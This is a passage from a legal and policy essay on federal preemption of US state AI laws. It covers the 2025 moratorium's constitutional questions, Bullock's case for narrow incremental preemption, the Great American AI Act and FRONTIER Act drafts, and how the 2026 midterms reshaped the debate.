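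Just Security's worry about a collapse also seems overstated, because Murphy would still have the same result on Riggs's reading. The betting provision kept state restrictions in place, so it gave no private person any freedom. A ban on state AI rules, by contrast, removes restrictions, and the developers who would otherwise face them are the obvious holders of a federal right.

This reading fits the Texas bill less well. Blocking a rule that binds only state agencies gives private actors no obvious new freedom, so that part of the moratorium looks like a direct order to a state. A court might have avoided the problem by interpreting the ban narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, one of Frazier and Thierer's models for AI preemption. In Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League (2004), the Court held that the act did not stop Missouri from keeping its own cities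 out of the telecommunications business.

The strict reading of Murphy also has a drawback. Goodman notes that some scholars think the decision would invalidate even a law like the Internet Tax Freedom Act.

Part of Riggs's article defends a pause on new state laws only, which is not what the House passed. If California banned students from writing essays with AI before such a pause, and Montana tried to do so afterwards, only Montana's students would be free to use it. That makes it harder to say what federal right Americans share. The House text avoided this difficulty by blocking both old and new laws. Riggs suggests that Congress could make the private right explicit by declaring everyone immune from civil liability under the state AI laws it wants to block. Riggs thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be unwise but lawful.

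### The Senate's broadband condition

The Senate drafts nominally relied on Congress's spending power. Congress can use grants to persuade states to do what it could not order them to do, because a state can turn the money down. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states that allowed drinking under 21. A grant condition must serve the general welfare, give states clear notice, relate to the federal program's purpose, and not violate another part of the Constitution. It also must not be coercive.

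In the Lawfare article *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) applied these tests to a later executive order that sought to attach AI conditions to about $21 billion of BEAD money. McGrail's main objection was that the broadband statute never mentions AI. The Senate draft would have addressed this objection by writing the condition into the statute. The harder questions depend on whether the condition covered only the new $500 million or also the existing $42.45 billion.

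The leading case on coercion is NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), in which the Court held that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid by threatening their existing Medicaid funds, which were over 10 percent of a state's budget. McGrail estimates that West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, had about 2.8 percent of a year's budget at stake in the $21 billion pool. If its share of the other sums were similar, the new $500 million would be worth less than 0.1 percent of its budget, which is plainly not coercive. The full $42.45 billion would be worth a little under 6 percent, which is probably still too small to be coercive, especially as it is one-time money. But threatening the full sum would resemble the threat in NFIB, since Congress would be using an old grant to enforce the terms of a new one.

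Clear notice was a bigger problem for the $42.45 billion. States already had BEAD agreements without any AI condition, and Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* says the amendment would have changed the rules "midstream". The Supreme Court has said that Congress may not surprise states with retroactive conditions. A defender could reply that a state would put its old grant at risk mainly by choosing to take new money. But the state would have had to understand that choice, and a governor could hardly have been sure which money was covered. Neenan (2025) reported in Broadband Breakfast that Cruz and Cantwell still disagreed about this on 30 June.

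The notice rule requires grant conditions to be unambiguous, so a court might have saved the provision by adopting Cruz's reading and limiting the condition to the $500 million. Arnold and Bullock thought the text was too clear for that, though LawAI later conceded that a court might disagree. Even on Cruz's reading, states would have had to guess which of their laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI under the final compromise.

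The new money was for AI infrastructure, so a condition about AI laws was closely related to it. The condition's link to the older grants for rural internet connections is weaker. It relies on AI increasing demand for fast networks, and McGrail points out that the same reasoning would let the government withhold broadband money over cryptocurrency laws. Even so, McGrail doubts that relatedness would decide a case about the executive order.

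All of this assumes the moratorium was a grant condition. The Center for American Progress read the Senate's first draft as a ban on every state, including those that refused the money. On that reading, the spending power could not have supported the ban, and Congress would have had to rely on the commerce power and argue convincingly that the ban was consistent with Murphy.

### The limits on states when Congress has not acted

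Frazier and Thierer also suggested that the Constitution already restricts state AI laws. They objected that SB 1047 would have let California "extraterritorially dictate AI development across the nation", and called this "constitutionally problematic". The relevant doctrine is the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts use to limit state laws even where Congress has not legislated. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) lists three concerns in the case law: discrimination against interstate commerce, regulation beyond a state's borders, and excessive burdens on commerce.

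The objection to regulation beyond a state's borders had become much weaker by 2025. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, even though most of the farms were in other states. According to National Review (2023), none of the justices accepted the producers' argument that state laws forcing changes to business elsewhere are almost always invalid, although four wanted lower courts to consider whether the law imposed an undue burden. Courts can still weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, but a challenger has to show more than effects in other states.

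SB 1047 was in one way easier to defend than the pork law, since a state can ordinarily regulate companies within its borders. In the Lawfare podcast *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Rozenshtein said that the bill was not unconstitutional and that a dormant Commerce Clause challenge would be hard to win, although he wanted Congress to preempt such bills. He added that the bill's effects were extraterritorial, but "not in the strictly legal sense".

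One can still argue that AI is different from pork. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* contends that AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than older technologies did, so some state laws may be invalid. A Harvard Law Review blog essay replies that companies can now tailor digital products to each state's rules, which makes claims of undue burden harder to prove. That seems right for a notice that a chatbot shows only to users in one state, but less convincing for rules on training, given Frazier's point about the cost of separate training runs.

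Frazier has kept looking for a constitutional limit. In August 2025, Frazier conceded in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that drawing the line is "no easy task". In July 2026, Frazier proposed a new "obstruction doctrine" in the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine*, while acknowledging that Ross narrowed the existing doctrine.

Ross strengthens the argument for action by Congress, because if courts will rarely stop states from influencing conduct elsewhere, Congress has to decide whether to stop them. Schmitt, a law professor at the University of Dayton, warns in the William & Mary Law Review that states such as California and Texas can now use their economic weight to exert this influence.

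### An audit law under three kinds of federal statute

Frazier and Thierer feared that New York would require developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor every year. Without a federal statute, such a state law would probably survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge, because it would treat local and out-of-state developers alike and one model could undergo audits for several states.

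Under the House's flat ban on enforcement, a developer could skip an audit required by state law and cite the ban if the state sued. The state would reply that Congress had commandeered it. If the court followed Riggs, the developer would win, and neither government would require an audit. If it followed Just Security, the ban would be void and the developer would have to do the audit.

Express preemption with a federal standard would weaken the state's position. If Congress required developers to publish safety plans and barred states from adding rules on the same subject, the statute would clearly regulate private companies, so a commandeering claim would probably fail. The state could still argue that audits are a different subject from published plans. Congress could prevent that dispute by mentioning audits in the statute.

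Under a funding condition, the state could keep its audit law by refusing the money. If the new $500 million were split evenly among the 50 states, each would get $10 million. A state that took its share and then enforced the audit law would lose that $10 million under Cruz's reading, but almost $860 million under Arnold and Bullock's. A state determined to keep its audits would therefore do better to refuse the new money from the start.

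### Which objections were strong

No court ruled on the moratorium, because it never became law. The strongest objections were to two parts of it, the threat to broadband money that states had already been promised and the ban's apparent reach into how states run their own agencies. The commandeering objection to the rest of the House text was serious, but Riggs has the better argument. This is a prediction about how a court would rule, because, as Hung notes, the Supreme Court has never directly considered a federal law that suspends state authority over an emerging field in this way. Hester and Marcus's general appeal to the Tenth Amendment was weak, and so was Frazier and Thierer's suggestion that SB 1047 was already unconstitutional.

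## What the defeat taught later attempts at preemption

On 20 November 2025, less than five months after the 99–1 vote, congressional Republicans made a late attempt to add AI preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the must-pass annual defense bill. Four days later, Lawfare published Bullock's *AI Federalism*. The fight over the moratorium had mostly been about whether to override state AI laws at all, while Bullock's article considers which laws Congress should displace and what federal policy should replace them. It argues that Congress should preempt fairly narrow categories of state law, step by step over years, in response to problems that have already appeared.

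### Airplanes and electricity

In Bullock's view, the moratorium was unprecedented because it combined sweeping preemption of state AI laws with no federal policy. He did not object to preemption as such, or even to preemption that leaves an industry less regulated. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, Congress loosened federal control of fares and routes because it expected competition to serve passengers better, and it stopped the states from filling the gap. But a ban on all state laws regulating airplanes would have been unthinkable, and the act left alone state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning, pilot licensing and even driving a plane on a public highway.

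The only comparably broad clauses he had found came with elaborate federal regulation. For example, states may not impose requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones, but the Food and Drug Administration regulates those devices in great detail. Companies seeking relief from state AI laws were presumably not asking for such detailed federal regulation.

Bullock argues from history that nobody can divide authority over a new technology in advance, because many of the problems don't exist yet. Airport noise involves both interstate travel, a federal concern, and the people who live near runways, a local one. A legislator a few years after the first flight could not have decided who should regulate it, because jet engines and modern airports didn't exist. Courts, Congress, local governments and federal agencies worked out an answer over decades.

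Electricity followed a similar course. In the 1880s, power stations supplied direct current to customers within a few miles, and cities did most of the regulation. Alternating current let companies send power much farther, and from 1907 states began to take over regulation. Courts then struck down state rules on sales across state lines. Congress responded in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales and intrastate transmission to the states.

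Bullock writes that if Congress had imposed a moratorium on state electricity laws early on, the federal government would have been stuck licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. That isn't quite right. The AI moratorium gave the federal government no such duties, so under a similar moratorium on electricity laws, more likely nobody would have done those jobs.

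The history also shows how Congress has behaved without showing that it behaved well. Dividing authority over electricity took about half a century, and someone who expects AI to transform the economy within ten years could reasonably say there isn't time for that. Bullock draws the opposite lesson from AI's speed. ChatGPT was only three years old when he wrote, so he argues that a division of authority fixed for ten years would almost certainly go out of date. That seems right about a ten-year ban, but it doesn't show that Congress can keep up any better by acting step by step.

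### Four rules and their cost

Bullock drew four rules from this history. One is that preemption should cover the same subjects as the federal policy that comes with it. If Congress protects whistleblowers at AI companies and makes frontier developers publish safety information, it can override state laws on those subjects, such as the matching parts of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. It should not use the same bill to override state rules on self-driving cars.

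Preemption should also target fairly narrow categories of law that Congress understands. Bullock's example was a proposal by Dean Ball, who had argued for preemption in Lawfare with Rozenshtein the year before. Under Ball's proposal, Congress would impose transparency duties on AI developers and, in exchange, preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health". Bullock liked that Ball had named and defined the categories, but thought "mental health" was much too broad, because Ball seemed to mean only laws on AI therapy.

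Congress may also decide that nobody should regulate a subject, as it did with airfares, but Bullock wants that to be a specific decision about a well-defined area. Most supporters of the moratorium did not claim to have made such a decision, and said a federal framework would come later. Bullock thought Congress would have less reason to pass the framework once it had already granted preemption. Finally, preemption should leave room for revision. Ball's plan would expire after three years, and Bullock suggested that two might be better.

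Bullock concedes some drawbacks of this gradual approach. Early state rules can become hard to undo, and a polarized Congress may struggle to pass one preemption law, let alone a series. He accepts both as reasonable arguments for acting early. But he replies that the state laws then in effect placed no significant burden on AI companies, and that a bad state law strengthens the case for preempting it, as Colorado's had done before it took effect. He adds that a long ban on state rules could build pressure for much harsher regulation once serious harms appeared.

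Colorado's replacement of its own law favors Bullock on entrenchment, though it is a single case. The point about Congress is harder to answer, because Bullock's method depends on a legislature that returns to the same subject repeatedly, and he thought Congress would most likely pass nothing during the current opening. But a Congress that rarely legislates also rarely corrects its mistakes, which is a reason to fear a broad ban as well. An expiry date helps only if Congress lets the ban expire, which it did not do with the internet tax moratorium.

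### What Chilson and Maroney took from 2025

The Scaling Laws year-end episode of 30 December 2025 drew more on how legislators behave than on history. Frazier and colleagues brought together Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and James Maroney, a Democratic state senator who has led Connecticut's work on AI legislation. Chilson thought Congress had not acted because its many hearings had not yet found problems that called for a large new framework, rather than because it was too dysfunctional. Where members agreed on a problem, as with sexual deepfakes made without consent, they passed a law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025.

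Rozenshtein pointed out that if inaction means that Congress sees no urgent need to regulate AI, it also means that Congress has not found state regulation bad enough to override. This supports Bullock's demand for a specific decision, because either side can cite congressional inaction in its favor.

Maroney said states act because legislators can see the harm. Surgeons adopted anesthesia faster than cleanliness, Maroney said, because they could see a patient in pain, while infected patients died at home two weeks later. Legislators likewise respond when a parent calls about fake nude images of a teenage daughter. Maroney also noted that the last major federal law on children's online privacy dates from 1998, before social media.

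Maroney's plans for 2026 were narrower than earlier bills. Connecticut's rules on automated decisions would cover only employment, and Maroney expected other states to concentrate on chatbots, transparency and particular industries. Bullock had hoped for this sort of trial and revision. It happened without federal preemption, though the threat of preemption may have encouraged it.

### The defense bill and the executive order

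The NDAA attempt failed. Chilson, in the episode with Frazier and colleagues, called it a "test case" for preemption. As in the June fight, supporters tried to add preemption late to a bill that members had to pass for other reasons. It is less clear whether the drafters had learned to offer some federal policy in return, since they had not published a text when Bullock wrote that the effort seemed unlikely to succeed.

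In December 2025 President Trump tried to get around Congress with an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so this one put pressure on states instead. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that might be unlawful and threatened to withhold federal funds, including the broadband money that McGrail discussed in Lawfare. It also called for a proposed federal framework for Congress to consider. Maroney found the order confusing but noted that it exempted child protection, one of the subjects that had led Blackburn to withdraw her support for the moratorium.

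The guests and hosts disagreed about whether the order would help. Rozenshtein worried that it could alienate potential allies in Congress and the states, and noted that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had come out strongly against it. Chilson expected little damage because such deals were already hard to reach, as the long, unsuccessful negotiations over a federal privacy law had shown.

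In the episode with Frazier and colleagues, Rozenshtein predicted that in 2026 Congress would not preempt state AI laws, courts would block the funding restrictions, lawsuits under the dormant Commerce Clause would go "essentially nowhere", and the industry would adapt to state rules. His prediction about Congress has held up, as has the one about the states, since Illinois and Colorado have both passed AI laws since then.

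The part about the courts is harder to judge. A court temporarily blocked Colorado's original law, and the state replaced it with a lighter one, which is close to what the White House wanted. But Colorado had already postponed the original law before the court blocked it, and abandoned it soon after, so the case offers little evidence of how the executive order's strategy would fare against a state that chose to fight.

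### A trade instead of a ban

On 4 June 2026, two members of the House released a draft bill that did offer federal rules in exchange for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to join him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. They argued for national rules on the grounds that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

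The draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo regular independent audits. It would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, into a separate agency with $100 million a year and the power to license the auditors. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The draft thus combines preemption with mandatory audits, which Frazier and Thierer had warned against a year earlier.

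In Lawfare in July, Bullock called this the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet introduced, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. He praised it because it could do things that states can't. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with a short, general one, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires audits, but the AI companies choose and pay the auditors, who will compete to be lenient unless someone sets standards for them. A federal agency that could write detailed rules might fix both problems.

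It might also not bother, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would oversee much of this, has been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock also found that an auditor could judge a company's precautions inadequate without the company clearly having to act, and that the whistleblower section would protect only people who report violations of federal law, whom state law already protects. Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix both gaps.

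The case for some federal law had become stronger. After months of trying to stop states from regulating frontier AI, the Trump administration was now regulating it one model at a time. On 12 June it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, which in effect forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock took no position on whether the order was wise, but he objected that the government had improvised it without due process, using powers written for other purposes.

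### How much the draft would preempt

Bullock's main complaint was about preemption. He wrote that the draft would be a very reasonable exchange of state rules for stronger federal ones on the same subjects if it displaced only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but he doubted that courts would read it so narrowly. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so a court would have to decide whether it covers only laws that regulate model development on their face or also laws that do so in effect.

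Bullock expected the broader test. In National Meat Association v. Harris, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Unlike Ross, the 2023 pork case, Harris involved a federal preemption clause, which barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California argued, in effect, that it was regulating sales, but the Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and was therefore preempted. Bullock argued that the same reasoning meant the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's new law on automated decisions and parts of a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also preempt chatbot safety laws like Idaho's, if companies could comply with them only by changing how they train their models.

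*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on the Out of Control Substack, says Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The draft defines a model as the set of learned numerical weights and treats a model as deployed once a developer makes it available for others to use or build on. A company that turns a finished model into a chatbot is therefore not developing a model, and the draft explicitly exempts state laws on what happens from deployment onward. The reply adds that chatbot companies can meet Idaho's requirements with filters, account settings and crisis protocols, without retraining the model.

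The reply is persuasive about chatbots. *National Meat* helps Bullock only where a company's only practical way to comply is to change the model, which doesn't seem to be true of the Idaho law. The law even exempts model developers from liability for violations by other companies that run chatbots.

The reply is weaker on automated decisions. It contrasts the few companies that can afford to train frontier models with the many that build applications. But the preemption clause covers "any" model, and the quoted definition of a model sets no minimum size. A lender that trains a small credit-scoring model would seem to be developing one, as would an employer that fine-tunes a purchased model to rank job applicants. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* concedes that the draft could preempt California's rules on using personal data to train decision-making tools. Colorado's law as a whole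 would probably survive, but the draft might preempt some of the duties it places on developers.

Bullock's main objection applies under either reading. States would be unable to pass stronger laws on model development for three years, however much the risks grew. The existing state laws were meant as a beginning, and states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal compromise adequate for 2026 could stay in place long after it became inadequate. Bullock also thought it made little political sense to preempt child safety laws in a bill with no child safety provisions.

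The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft bill from industry, civil society and labor groups, and a House Democratic commission on AI said the bill did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

### The narrower bill and the midterms

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", which is very close to Bullock's advice. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. On that description, most of the argument over Colorado and Idaho no longer applies, but Bullock's worry about future frontier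 safety laws remains because the bill would block those laws.

One provision in the same summary looks like an answer to the Fable 5 episode. The bill would create a procedure for emergency orders against a frontier model, and this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

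LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no step after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. House committees approved 11 other AI bills, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concluded that the result had upended Republican plans to preempt state AI and privacy laws. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), strong AI legislation was now much more likely, though AI had not decided most people's votes. Voters also passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers,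 much as Chilson had predicted when asked what would dominate AI politics in 2026.

Lawfare's own analysis, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick 2026), published on 7 December, is more cautious about the states. It expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but suggests the elections could also bring a federal standard. Both could happen if the standard preempts little or no state law.

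Democrats can't write that standard alone. On election night they seemed likely to hold up to 56 Senate seats, at least four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Trump can also veto any bill, as *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out, and Democrats are far from the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. In 2025 Republicans needed Democratic votes for an ordinary preemption bill, so they would have had to offer federal rules in return. From January 2027 Democrats will need Republican votes and Trump's signature to pass federal rules, and the obvious thing to offer is some preemption. The FRONTIER Act would be a natural place to start, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January.
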